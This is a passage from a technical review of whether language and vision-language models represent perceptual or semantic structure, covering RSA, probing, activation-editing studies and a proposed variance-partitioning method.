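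Singh and Chopra scored the match in two ways. The first was RSA with Spearman correlation. For the second, they drew a two-dimensional map of each table, with similar stimuli close together, then rotated or reflected the model's map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The Procrustes score measures how well the two maps then fit. They plot both scores across the layers but do not list the peak values.

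In general, the match was weak in early layers, peaked at an intermediate one and declined towards the output. The pattern varied between domains and models:

- Colours formed a circle resembling the colour wheel. Their match rose and fell in both Llama models and Gemma, but in Qwen it recovered briefly in deeper layers before falling again.
- Tones formed an arc in order of frequency, which became distorted in later layers.
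- Tastes matched early, then lost the match quickly and unevenly. Their Procrustes scores were high, but their RSA scores were lower than those of the other domains.
- Emotions kept most of their match through the later layers.

The high Procrustes scores for taste overstate how well the models capture it, and the low RSA scores are a better guide. RSA scores average 0 for unrelated tables, but Procrustes scores average above 0 because rotating one map to fit the other always produces some agreement. The human taste data cover ten flavours, and two unrelated maps of ten evenly scattered points score about 0.4 on average if both are scaled to the same size. For the 25 tones in the pitch data, the average is about 0.2.

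The prompts explain part of the rise. At first, a token's activations depend only on that token, and each layer then adds information from the tokens before it. Every pitch prompt ends in "Hz", so the last token's activations start out the same for all tones. A colour prompt ends with the last characters of the code, which give only the amount of blue. No model could match the human table well at that point, whatever it had learnt about pitch or colour. The taste prompts may instead raise the match in the earliest layers. Four of the ten flavours are sugar, salt-sugar, acid-sugar and quinine-sugar, and if all four prompts end in the same token, those layers will group them because they share a word. People may also confuse sweet mixtures with one another, so the shared word alone could produce a match.

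The later decline is also hard to interpret. Singh and Chopra attribute it to the models' increasing specialisation for the task, which is plausible because the last layers prepare a prediction of the next token. But as in Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, colour information may remain usable even though other features account for most of the distance.

Emotion fits the "perceptual" label least well. The human table for emotion comes from ratings of words, and the pleasantness of a feeling belongs with the social-affective features that Dima and colleagues separated from visual ones. The emotion structure, which was the most persistent in the study, is therefore also the closest to ordinary word meaning.

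Singh and Chopra compared the activations only with human data, not with any language-derived candidate. For emotion, fastText embeddings of the same words would have been the obvious choice. For colour and pitch, a table of numerical differences between the codes or frequencies would have been useful. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the match only the perceptual table explains. Singh and Chopra caution that the match is evidence of similar structure, not of human-like perception.

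### Perceptual content learnt from language

Adding a language-derived table would show whether simpler word statistics can account for the match. It would not decide whether the structure is "perceptual" or "language-derived", since both labels can apply to a text-only model, whose colour structure has perceptual content but was learned from text.

Suppose that a text-only model's table for colour words correlates at 0.60 with human colour judgements and at 0.55 with fastText embeddings, and that the judgements and embeddings correlate at 0.80. In a variance partition, the judgements and embeddings together explain 0.37 of the variance in the model's table. Of this, 0.07 is unique to the judgements, 0.01 is unique to the embeddings, and 0.29 is shared.

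The shared 0.29 does not show whether the model's representations are perceptual or semantic, just as it would not for a brain region. The model has never received an image, though, so it must have learnt them from text. The 0.07 that only human judgements explain therefore cannot have come from seeing colours. It would mean that, from text, the model learnt colour relations that fastText missed. A vision network could have learnt the same relations from pixels, so "unique to the perceptual table" means something different for a text-only model.

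Marjieh and colleagues provide evidence that language shapes such structure. They asked people and GPT-4 to name the same 330 colour samples in English and Russian, giving GPT-4 the samples as codes. Russian has separate basic words for darker blue (*siniy*) and lighter blue (*goluboy*), and GPT-4 divided the blues between them when prompted in Russian. It favoured *siniy* for 18 samples and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. The codes were the same in both languages, so the difference between GPT-4's English and Russian naming came from the language of the prompt.

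People can also learn perceptual content from language. Abdou and colleagues cite research showing that people blind from birth know a good deal about which colours are similar and what colours objects have.

In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams (2025) objects to inferring too quickly from a match between activations and colour space that the activations represent colours. The match could be a coincidence, or the activations might track how people use colour words and resemble colour space only because usage does. The effect of phrases such as "Red Army" makes the second possibility serious.

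Williams holds that a matching structure represents something only if the system uses the match and this use explains the system's success at a task. His example is the place cells in a rat's hippocampus, each of which is most active in one location. The connections between these cells mirror the distances between places, and several models of navigation explain how the rat could use these connections to find the shortest route. Williams takes seriously the possibility that text-only models meet an equivalent condition, but a correlation between tables cannot establish that they do.

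One could test whether the model's answers about colour depend on the structure by changing the activations along a direction for hue, as Lampinen and colleagues did for other features. Neither Abdou and colleagues nor Singh and Chopra did this, so their results support only the weaker claim that the activations distinguish colour words partly in the way people distinguish colours.

### What text conveys less well

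Text conveys some kinds of perceptual content better than others. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared people's ratings of about 4,442 words with ratings from language models. One set of human ratings, the Glasgow Norms, came from 829 people. The rated properties fell into three domains: non-sensorimotor, such as emotion; sensory, such as how strongly people experience something by smell; and motor, such as how much an action involves the hand. The researchers also compared the similarities between words within each domain, because two words can have similar ratings on one property but differ on others. In an example from the Hong Kong Polytechnic University, pasta and roses may have similar ratings for smell, although pasta is closer to noodles in appearance and taste.

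The models were most similar to people in the non-sensorimotor domain, less similar in the sensory domain and least similar in the motor domain. This is a gradual decline, so the words "but not" in the title overstate the result.

The decline may differ from the correlation of 0.89 for colour because the two studies asked for different things. Marjieh and colleagues asked how similar two colours were, and gave the colours as numbers. Xu and colleagues asked how strongly thousands of different things engage each sense or part of the body. People often write that turquoise is a kind of blue, but they seldom write about how much climbing a ladder involves their feet. A text-only model may therefore learn how colours relate to one another but little about what handling an object is like.

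Xu and colleagues also compared GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on images and text, with the text-only GPT-3.5 and PaLM. The models trained on images were significantly more similar to people, particularly in properties related to vision. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its access to images. In Marjieh and colleagues' study of six senses, GPT-4 improved on the average of the other two models by 0.15 for colour and by 0.16 for both pitch and taste. Images are unlikely to teach a model about pitch, so they attribute the improvement to richer training on text. A gain concentrated in visual properties is better evidence for an effect of images than a general gain, but other differences between the models could still explain it.

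*Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models gave ratings closer to people's, although every model's ratings differed from people's more than people's differed from one another. GPT-4's ratings were closer to people's than those of GPT-4o, a newer model that OpenAI trained on images and sound as well as text, so adding images and sound to the training data does not guarantee more human-like ratings.

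A model may also give poor sensorimotor ratings even when its activations contain the relevant information. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved a model's ratings. The model may have learnt new information, or it may have learnt to express information already in its activations on a rating scale. Comparing its activations before and after the training could help distinguish these explanations.

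### Image training and word representations

Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, regard the study by Xu and colleagues as a way to separate what different kinds of experience contribute to concepts. Bavaresco and Fernández (2025), in *Experiential Semantic Information and Brain Alignment*, compared SimCSE and MCSE, two models that are more closely matched. Both start from BERT and were trained further on the same million Wikipedia sentences, but MCSE was also trained on 83,000 captioned images.

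The researchers gave the models 320 nouns in neutral sentences such as "Someone mentioned the submarine", without images. They compared the activations with people's ratings of the nouns on 48 attributes, including vision, motion and harm, and with fMRI data from 36 people who had read the nouns and rated how often they encountered each thing.

Image training lowered the Spearman correlation with the ratings from 0.52 for SimCSE to 0.45 for MCSE. BERT scored 0.53 and also beat VisualBERT, a version trained with images. CLAP, which learnt from sounds and their captions, scored only 0.03. The two text-only models also matched the brain data better than their image-trained counterparts. When the researchers removed the part of MCSE's table that SimCSE's could predict, the remainder had a correlation of 0.00 with the brain data. The same was true of VisualBERT after they removed what BERT's table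 could predict, so image training apparently added nothing detectable there.

Sentences that resembled captions improved the match for all the models, but the text-only models stayed ahead. For the 160 nouns that name objects rather than events, BERT and VisualBERT no longer differed reliably, while SimCSE remained ahead of MCSE. The ratings are an imperfect measure of perceptual content. Some of the attributes, such as pleasantness and time, are not perceptual, and the ratings for colour and sound are too general to capture details such as an object's exact shade.

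Bavaresco and Fernández also tested how much of each model's match with the brain was independent of the ratings. VisualBERT's correlation with the brain was about 0.12, and 0.06 remained after accounting for the ratings, which they describe as 50%. Measured as variance, the independent part is closer to a quarter of what VisualBERT explained, and less than half a percent of the total variance.

*Vision-Language Models Align with Human Neural Representations in Concept Processing* (Bavaresco, de Heer Kloots et al., 2026) reports the opposite ranking, using different brain data. The study compared ten models, six of them trained on images, with the brain activity of 16 people who thought about the meaning of 180 words shown either in sentences or with pictures.

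When the words appeared in sentences, VisualBERT matched the brain's language areas best, with a correlation of 0.10, followed by LXMERT, another image-trained model, at 0.08. Both did reliably better than BERT. However, LLaVA and IDEFICS2, which combine an image encoder with a large language model, did no better in these areas than Llama 3 and Mistral, the language models inside them. A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variance. The text-only models also matched the visual areas to some extent.

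With pictures, the image-trained models had a much larger advantage, and VisualBERT reached 0.48 in the visual areas. But these models received the pictures, while the text-only models received only the word, so the researchers repeated the comparison without giving any model the pictures. The match fell sharply for VisualBERT, CLIP, ALIGN and LLaVA, but hardly changed for LXMERT and IDEFICS2. LXMERT now had the best match, and IDEFICS2 still did better than Mistral. Some image-trained models had therefore depended on the picture they were given, while others seem to have learnt something from images that remained when they processed a word alone.

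BERT did better than VisualBERT in the first study but worse in the second. The researchers suggest that isolated words may not have prompted people to think of what things look like, whereas sentences and pictures did. This explanation needs a direct test, because the studies also differ in their words, participants and brain areas, and the differences between models are small. VisualBERT's best layer for the sentences was its first, which suggests that its advantage comes mostly from the embeddings of single words rather than from later processing.

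Neither study shows that image training makes a model's word representations more perceptual. A better match with the brain could instead come from better information about meaning, and the 2026 study had no table of perceptual features to compare with the language-derived one. Abdou and colleagues did have a perceptual target, but in preliminary tests of VisualBERT and VideoBERT they found no major difference for colour words.

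### Vision-language models comparing rocks

Image training should matter more when the input is an image. In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) used 360 photographs of rocks, 12 of each of 30 geological types. They had vision-language models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9. For CLIP and the image classifier ResNet-50, they instead calculated distances between activations.

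They then turned each set of similarities into a map with eight dimensions. They rotated each map and stretched or shrank its dimensions to fit a human map whose dimensions include lightness, grain size, shininess and red–green hue. They also used each map to predict how people who had learnt ten types of rock would classify 120 photographs. The table shows some of the maps' correlations with the human dimensions, and the percentage of variance in people's classifications that each map explained.

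| Source of the map | Lightness | Shininess | Hue | Classifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 89.5% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.41 | 86.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 75.7% |
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.09 | 72.9% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 55.0% |
| People's ratings | – | – | – | 83.5% |

A low hue score does not show that a model lacks information about hue. When the researchers increased GPT-4o's map from eight dimensions to ten, its correlation with hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. The ratings already contained hue information that the eight-dimensional map did not capture. Extra dimensions might also raise the scores of CLIP and ResNet-50. The ranking also confounds model type with measurement method, because the vision-language models compared both photographs at once, while CLIP and ResNet-50 processed each photograph separately.

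GPT-4o's map predicted people's classifications better than a map built from people's similarity ratings. Sanders and colleagues suggest that the model gives a less noisy version of human perception. Noise is a plausible explanation, because most pairs had only one or two human ratings. But GPT-4o may also have recognised some of the rocks. If it rated two pieces of granite as more alike because it identified both as granite, its map would separate rock types more clearly and predict classifications better without representing the rocks' appearance more accurately. Celebrities' biographies affected people's ratings of remembered faces in a similar way.

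The fit to the perceptual dimensions does not rule this out. Qwen2.5-VL had the best average fit across the eight dimensions, slightly ahead of GPT-4o, but its map predicted classifications less well than people's ratings did. Something other than those dimensions must therefore contribute to GPT-4o's success. A table recording which photographs show the same type of rock would be a useful second candidate. If it still explained part of GPT-4o's ratings after the researchers controlled for lightness, grain and the other visible properties, knowledge of rock types would be a likely source. However, a visible property missing from the human dimensions could produce the same result.

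## Experiments that change appearance, meaning or the question asked

More correlations on the same rock photographs cannot rule out every unmeasured visible property as the source of GPT-4o's ratings, but researchers can test such properties one at a time by changing the photographs. Removing the colour keeps each rock's type and shape, so it should change a representation of colour but not one of rock type. Researchers can also change meaning while keeping appearance similar. A lemon and a lemon-shaped bar of soap look alike but have different uses, so only a representation of what things are or do should separate them.

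Each experiment tests only the property the researcher changed, and many edits change more than intended. For example, cutting a dog out of a photograph removes its outline and fur along with its meaning.

### Altered photographs and altered captions

He, Trott and Khosla (2025), in *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels*, altered the inputs of vision models trained only on images (DINOv2) and language models trained only on text (BLOOM and OpenLLaMA). They used 1,000 COCO photographs and their captions. For each pair of layers, they used ridge regression to predict one model's activations from the other's. They scored each pair by the correlation between predicted and actual activations on held-out items, averaged over units.

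The score was low between the earliest layers of the two models and rose through the middle and late ones. Early language layers could predict late vision layers, but only late vision layers predicted language layers well. The researchers infer that language models move away from surface form at an earlier layer than vision models do. The inputs alone may explain this, because a caption already names the objects.

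They then altered the photographs or the captions and measured the change in score for eight pairs of models. The table gives t-values, which are the average fall in score divided by its standard error. Positive values mean the match got worse, and values beyond 2.36 in either direction are significant at the 5% level.

| Change | Predicting vision from language | Predicting language from vision |
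|---|---|---|
| Photograph in greyscale | −0.84 | −1.34 |
| Photograph rotated by 15° | −1.76 | −3.12 |
| Only the foreground objects kept | 3.43 | 7.25 |
| Only the background kept | 10.13 | 11.71 |
| Only the caption's nouns kept | no reliable fall | 3.60 |
| Only its nouns and verbs kept | no reliable fall | 5.36 |
| Caption's words scrambled | no reliable fall | 22.82 |

Dividing a t-value by √8 gives the average fall as a multiple of the standard deviation of the falls across the eight pairs. The result is 1.2 to 4.1 for removing part of the photograph and 8.1 for scrambling the caption. These figures measure how consistent the falls were, not how large. He and colleagues report that removing part of a photograph lowered the score more when they predicted vision from language, even though the t-values are higher for predicting language from vision. The pairs also reuse the same models,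 so they are not eight independent tests.

The edits support a more modest conclusion than the researchers' claim that the two kinds of model share a "truly semantic" code. DINOv2 learns to produce similar outputs for altered versions of a picture, typically including versions without colour, so it should tolerate greyscale whether or not it tracks meaning. Removing the objects or the background also removes many shapes and textures. A fairer comparison would cover a random area of the same size, or replace a brown dog with a white one in another pose. A regression fitted to grey photographs can also absorb any shift in activations that they all share, so a stable score shows that information related to the captions survived, but doesn't show that the activations were unchanged.

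The scrambled captions matched the photographs less well than the nouns-only captions, even though they contain all the same nouns. Word order may carry meaning that the vision models also capture, such as who is chasing whom. But scrambled sentences are also unlike the text language models are trained on, which could itself weaken the match. Changing "the dog chases the man" to "the man chases the dog" would alter the meaning while keeping the sentence grammatical.

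With language models from the Qwen, Phi-3 and SmolLM families, however, removing colour did lower the match (t = 8.14 and 2.72), and so did every change to the captions, in both directions. The researchers suggest that these models are sensitive to colour words in the captions. If a caption mentions a red bus, colour is part of its meaning, so converting the image to greyscale changes more than appearance. When the researchers measured the match by centred kernel alignment instead of regression, keeping only the objects no longer lowered it significantly, but keeping only the background still did.

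Another of their experiments varied appearance and kept meaning roughly constant. They generated several pictures from the captions of each photograph and averaged the pictures' activations. The match with language improved as they added pictures, up to about seven. Averaging cancels details that differ between the pictures, so those details apparently contributed little to the match.

What remains after such averaging may be fairly coarse. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten nearest neighbours of each picture in DINOv2 with those of its caption in OpenLLaMA. The overlap was 13.5% among 1,024 items but only 0.8% among 15 million. Given a picture of a car and its caption, both models may pick another car in a small collection because nothing closer is available, whereas in a large one the vision model can find a car in the same pose and the language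 model a caption about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the neighbourhoods in proportion to the collection, the agreement held steady, which suggests that the models share broad categories but little of the detail within them.

Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, applied the same measure to every pair of layers in newer models. The overlap peaked at 14.3%, in late layers but never the final ones. Two vision models, or two language models, overlapped by about 50%.

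### One picture, two questions

A researcher can also leave the picture unchanged and alter the question. Any difference in the activations then comes from the words. Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model, in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*. The model turns patches of the picture into image tokens and processes them together with the words. Each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the text had to come before the picture to affect the image tokens.

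For the RSA, the researchers made 36 pictures of single objects, such as a red square or a blue heart, covering every combination of six colours and six shapes. The model received every picture twice, once after "What is the shape of this object?" and once after "What is the color of this object?". At each layer, they averaged the activations of the object's tokens and computed the cosine similarity of every pair of pictures. They correlated these similarities with two tables. One contained a 1 for pairs with the same shape and a 0 for all others, and the other did the same for colour.

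Of the 630 pairs, 90 share a shape, 90 share a colour and none share both, so the two tables correlate at only −0.17. This design avoids most of the overlap that makes natural photographs hard to interpret.

The shape table fitted better than the colour table after both questions, but the colour question lowered the fit with shape and raised the fit with colour. A direct comparison of the two sets of similarities showed that, after the shape question, objects of different shapes became less similar to one another at layers 16, 19 and 22, while objects of the same shape stayed as similar or became more so. The effect of the colour question was weaker and came later, at layers 25 and 28.

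The fit with shape could have fallen without the model losing information about shape. For example, if sharing a shape adds 2 to the similarity of two pictures and sharing a colour adds 1, the similarities correlate at 0.88 with the shape table and 0.32 with the colour table. If the contribution of colour doubles and that of shape stays the same, both correlations become 0.65.

Song and colleagues therefore also measured colour and shape separately, using a method from *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (Savietto, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) that finds a direction for each colour and shape. The direction for "square", for example, is the average activation of all squares minus the average of all objects. The further an object's activations lie along this direction, the more strongly they encode "square". In pictures of several objects, an instruction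 to focus on shape moved each object's activations further along the direction for its shape, and an instruction to focus on colour did the same for colour.

Under the shape instruction, the activations also moved away from shapes that were not in the picture, which the researchers interpret as active suppression. However, this may just result from how the shape directions were calculated. The six directions are differences from a common average, so before rescaling they sum to about zero, and moving towards one means moving away from the other five on average.

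The experiment shows that a question can change the balance between two perceptual features, but not that it can change a representation from perceptual to semantic. The shape table cannot establish that the grouping is purely visual, because objects with the same shape also have the same name. Late layers may group squares because the model is about to produce the word "square". A table with degrees of visual similarity, in which a circle is closer to a heart than to a cross, could help separate the visual explanation from the naming one.

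### Changing the activations to change the answer

Song and colleagues also changed the activations to test whether they affect the model's answers. An object's activations differ depending on whether the question refers to it, so the researchers first used the average difference as a marker of relevance, a direction they could add or subtract. When the model was asked how many green shapes a picture contained, adding the marker to a blue cross raised the answer from 1 to 2. Such changes succeeded in about 60% of counting questions and almost always in yes/no and spatial questions. Random directions of the same length did worse. Markers derived from the simple drawings also worked on photographs.

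This shows that the model uses the marker, but the marker encodes which object matters, not its colour or shape. To test colour and shape, the researchers asked the model what was to the left or right of a given object and froze the correct object's activations from a chosen layer onwards. This weakened the model's preference for the correct object's colour or shape over the other object's, even when freezing began in the last layers. But freezing stops every change to those tokens, so the test does not isolate the effect of strengthening colour or shape information.

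In a more selective test, the researchers added or subtracted the direction for a particular colour or shape at layers 20, 22 and 24. Adding the correct attribute to the correct object strengthened the model's preference for it, and subtracting it weakened the preference. The same edit to the other object had a much smaller effect. This is the study's best evidence that the model uses these attributes. However, the researchers measured the change in the model's preference between two answers and do not report how often its answer changed.

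### Questions that set appearance against knowledge

A picture of a blue strawberry puts perception and meaning in more direct conflict. In *Pixels Versus Priors*, Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues (2025) recoloured 575 pictures of objects and asked three vision-language models either "What color is this strawberry?" or "What color are most strawberries?". The right answer to the second question is red, whatever the picture shows. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

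| Model | "This", usual colour | "This", recoloured | "Most", usual colour | "Most", recoloured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Next | 82 | 82 | 84 | 38 |
| Qwen2-VL | 85 | 84 | 87 | 47 |
| Janus-Pro | 87 | 83 | 85 | 43 |

The recoloured pictures hardly affected answers about the object shown, but they roughly halved the accuracy of answers about objects in general. To investigate why, the researchers applied LLaVA-Next's output step to the activations of its earlier layers. After a "most" question, the usual colour became more probable in the middle to late layers, but the colour in the picture overtook it near the end. After a "this" question, the colour in the picture was already more probable than the usual colour by the middle layers. Whether the activations favoured stored knowledge or visible colour for the same picture therefore depended on the layer and the question.

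The researchers could also push the model's answers towards what the picture showed. They subtracted the activations after "most" questions from those after "this" questions and added the difference to the last token's activations. This changed 92.5% of colour answers and 74.6% of size answers from the usual value to the one shown. Adding the difference can therefore control the output, but it may do so by turning a "most" question into a "this" question. The result does not show where the model stores the colour of strawberries.

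Models sometimes answer against the visible evidence. In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026), many models still give the well-known answer to classic visual illusions after the images have been edited to make that answer wrong. They may have memorised answers to these famous pictures, whereas few would have memorised an answer about a blue strawberry.

The wording of a prompt can also change how much a model relies on each of two visible cues. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2024) used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Among answers that named either object, 96% of people's answers matched the shape, compared with 22% of an ordinary image classifier's. For one vision-language model, changing only the prompt moved this share between 49% and 72%, with little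 effect on accuracy.

How closely a text-only model's representations match a vision model's can depend on the prompt. In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave Qwen3 a caption and had it continue the text. A prompt to imagine seeing the scene brought the average activations over the continuation closer to those of the vision model DINOv2 and further from those of an audio model. A prompt to imagine hearing it did the reverse. Without a continuation, these cues did not improve the match. The benefit therefore probably comes from the descriptions that the model wrote and then processed. Removing the sensory words from those descriptions lowered the match.

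The label "perceptual" or "semantic" therefore applies to a model's representation only for a particular layer, set of inputs and task. The task includes the exact prompt and whether the model has begun to answer. For example, a match measured after a neutral caption may not hold once a user asks a question.

### Information that is present but not used

A representation can also contain information that has no effect on the answer. Huang and Chang (2025) showed this in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, using a vision network trained to count black shapes on a grid. They trained a simple classifier, or probe, to predict the total count from a single token. In the final layers, the probe could predict the count from one object's token with over 90% accuracy.

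They then used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They took an object's token from a picture with two objects and used it to replace the same object's token in a picture with one. Doing this in the final layers left the network's answer at 1, although the copied token contained the count of 2. Doing it in the middle layers, where the probe did much worse, changed the answer to 2. By the final layers, the network had apparently stopped using the object tokens and relied on a separate token that collects information for the output. The study covers only one small network and 20 pairs of pictures, but one clear case is enough to show that a probe can find information in a layer without the network using it there.

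Larger models also leave visual information unused. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) compared vision-language models with direct readouts of their visual encoders on tasks such as judging depth. The full models did much worse, often no better than chance. Yet Fu and colleagues could recover the visual information at every layer about as well as from the encoder. Training the language component helped most, so they attribute the failure to how that component uses the visual information. An RSA of these layers could therefore show a strong match with a perceptual table even if the models' answers hardly depended on the visual information.

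To show that a network uses information, researchers must change that information and observe the effect. One way is to remove it, as Elazar and colleagues did in 2021 with amnesic probing, which deletes the directions from which a probe can read a property and measures how the model's behaviour changes. As *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) explains, they compared the result with deleting the same number of random directions, because any large deletion may do damage. Another way is to replace the information with that from a different input, as in patching. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) adds that an edit must leave unrelated information intact, and compares its edits with random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target.

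A tennis ball and a lemon would suit a perceptual-or-semantic test because they look alike. Using many objects of varied appearance, a researcher could find the direction in a layer's activations that separates fruit from sports equipment, then move the ball's activations along it towards fruit. If the model then answered that the object is edible but still called it yellow and round, this would be good evidence that it uses category information from that layer. Moving the activations along a colour direction should change the answer about colour but not the one about edibility.

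An edit that leaves the answer unchanged is harder to interpret. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point out that later parts of a network can partly compensate for damage to earlier ones. The model might also hold a second copy of the information in other tokens. The researcher would therefore have to repeat the edit at other layers and on all the object's tokens before concluding that the model ignores the category.

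## How to classify the representations of an AI system

Editing a layer's activations can show that a model uses category information from that layer, but not whether category or appearance explains more of the variation in activations across inputs. Partitioning the variance in the activations would measure this. Researchers have published such partitions for similarity judgements and brain recordings, but apparently none that divides a language model's activations between perceptual and language-derived predictors. The procedure described here is therefore a proposal, which combines methods that researchers have used separately but not tested together.

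### The closest published analyses

Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, predicted the activations of speech and text models from sets of features, then removed one set at a time. The resulting drop in R² measures that set's unique contribution to the prediction. For the speech model wav2vec2, the sets were acoustic measurements (such as pitch), the probabilities of different speech sounds, speaker identity, grammar, and fastText word embeddings. At every layer of wav2vec2, removing the acoustic features lowered R² more than removing speaker identity did. Removing the fastText embeddings lowered R² more than removing grammar did, both in wav2vec2 and in the text model BERT.

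For wav2vec2, this is close to the partition needed here, because acoustic features are perceptual and fastText embeddings are derived from language. But the researchers removed two feature sets together only when both were in the same experiment. One experiment covered acoustics, speech sounds and speaker, and the other covered grammar and words, so they do not report how much variance sound and words share. The candidate features for BERT included no perceptual ones.

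Shimizu and colleagues used sound to predict the activations of GPT-2, a text-only model, as a side check on the features for their brain study. Two sets of features that describe the sound spectrum of a podcast explained no significant unique variance in the activations, as expected for a model that never receives sound. An estimate of whether anyone was speaking, also computed from the audio, explained a small but significant unique part. Semantic, grammatical and phonetic features each explained much more. The phonetic features probably did so because a word's pronunciation follows its spelling and nearly identifies the word. Features that look perceptual can therefore predict a text-only model's activations through the form of the words.

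### The claim and the inputs

The researcher should first write down a claim that specifies the system, the layer, the type of input and the prompt. An example is "After a neutral prompt, layer 20 of this vision-language model arranges photographs of household objects mainly by what they are for." A partition can test that claim, but not whether training on captions produced the arrangement. Testing that would require a second model trained identically but without captions. The researcher should also include the thresholds for each possible outcome in the written claim, because it is easy to justify different ones after seeing the results.

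Running many inputs through an AI system takes little effort, so the researcher can start with several thousand photographs or words and compute every candidate table for all of them. The researcher then draws many random sets from this pool and keeps the one in which the perceptual and language-derived tables correlate least, as Groen and colleagues did for scenes. The best criterion is the highest correlation between any perceptual table and any language-derived one, because a low average can hide a pair that correlates strongly.

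Minimising the correlation can produce a set of inputs that barely differ in one feature. If the set contains only round objects, for example, the shape table hardly varies and no layer can match it. Each table should therefore keep most of the spread it has in the whole pool. Researchers should also choose the inputs without using the system's activations, or they could unintentionally pick inputs that favour one outcome.

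Word sets can sometimes be designed to cross appearance with meaning. For instance, a set could combine five colours with five kinds of thing, so that "lemon" shares a colour with "canary" and a kind with "lime". A table of shared colours and a table of shared kinds then correlate at −0.20 with one word per combination, and at −0.09 with two. The larger set is preferable because negatively correlated candidates can make the shared part negative. Some combinations are hard to fill, since few fruits are blue.

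At this stage, the researcher should also draw a second set from the pool and leave it unused until they have finished analyzing the first.

### Layers, tokens and prompts

It is best to analyse every layer and report all the results, because the outcome can depend on which layer is chosen. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), raters labelled 3% of the dimensions from early layers of vision networks as semantic, and 19% of those from the penultimate layers.

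A vision-language model offers more choices of which representations to classify, because it has an image encoder, a language model and a projector, a small network that converts the encoder's output into the language model's format. Models in the widely used LLaVA family typically pass on the encoder's penultimate layer. The encoder's last layer then has no effect on the answer, so classifying it doesn't show what the language model can use. *Seeing Before Answering* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested two such models on seven sets of tasks and found that in 13 of the 14 combinations, the model would have answered more accurately with a different encoder layer. It also found that the projector changes the geometry of the activations, so a claim about what the language model receives should rest on activations recorded after the projector.

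The prompt affects the result as much as the layer does. Schiekiera and colleagues compared language models' activations for nouns with the models' own choices of related words. When the prompt asked for a word's meaning or set an association task, the match peaked about 30% of the way through the network. When they averaged a word's activations over 50 ordinary sentences, the match peaked at about 72%. The layer that appears most semantic can therefore change with the prompt, and testing at least two prompts shows whether it does.

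Examples in the prompt can make the activations more stable. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* prompted the language model LLaMA3-70B to predict a word from its description, after some examples of the task. The similarities between concepts after one example correlated at 0.80 with those after 120 examples, and this rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. If the prompt contains definitions, the language-derived candidate should not be an embedding of the same definitions, because shared wording alone could produce a match.

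### Several candidates of each kind

Every candidate has weaknesses, so one of each kind is not enough. Studies of people, brains and vision networks have revealed most of the weaknesses in the table.

| Candidate | Kind | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Measured properties, such as colour or pitch | Perceptual | Omits whatever nobody measured |
| Human ratings of appearance | Perceptual | Reflects meaning too, especially if raters see only names |
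| Image-only network | Perceptual | Also groups inputs by category in late layers |
| Object names | Language-derived | Can mix up the senses of a word such as "bat" |
| Captions | Language-derived | Describe what is visible |
| Definitions | Language-derived | Often mention shape and colour |

Researchers should measure many properties of the inputs, because the properties that best match a network's representations can change with the inputs. *Human-like cross-language generalisation in deep neural speaker embeddings and its acoustic foundations* (2026) compared a speaker-recognition network's representations with many acoustic measurements of the speakers' voices. The best match for pairs of Cantonese recordings was how quickly the voice's energy falls between 2 and 5 kHz (0.47), while the best match for pairs of English recordings was how regular the voice's vibration is (0.43). A researcher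 who had measured only one of these properties would have concluded that the network tracked perceptual features much more closely in one language than in the other.

Even purely sensory human ratings overlap with language. In *Chinese sensorimotor and embodiment norms for 3,000 lexicalized concepts* (2026), text embeddings predicted people's ratings of their sensory and bodily experience of things. Across 2,859 words, the table of predicted ratings correlated at 0.54 with the table of real ones. The embeddings recovered visual properties better than taste and smell. A partition of a text-only model may therefore separate the candidates better with ratings of smell than with ratings of appearance, but the resulting claim would then be about smell.

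The language-derived tables also need variety, because "similar in meaning" can refer to different relations. Papadimitriou and Prince (2025), in *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, compared the embeddings that the language model Pythia assigns to whole words with people's ratings. The embeddings correlated at 0.56 with ratings of similarity, as between a car and a truck, but only at 0.21 with ratings of relatedness, as between a car and a road. The older GloVe embeddings correlated with both about equally, at 0.59 and 0.50. A partition with GloVe as its only language-derived candidate would therefore underestimate how far Pythia's embeddings follow meaning. Adding a table of categories or human similarity ratings would help prevent this.

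The researcher can enter all the perceptual tables as one block and all the language-derived tables as another. They can then repeat the partition with single tables, such as colour against captions, to check whether the outcome depends on a particular table.

### Circular candidates

The language-derived candidate should not come from the system under test or a closely related one. Such a candidate shares what the system has learnt, including its perceptual features, so a match between them is only weak evidence that the system tracks semantic features.

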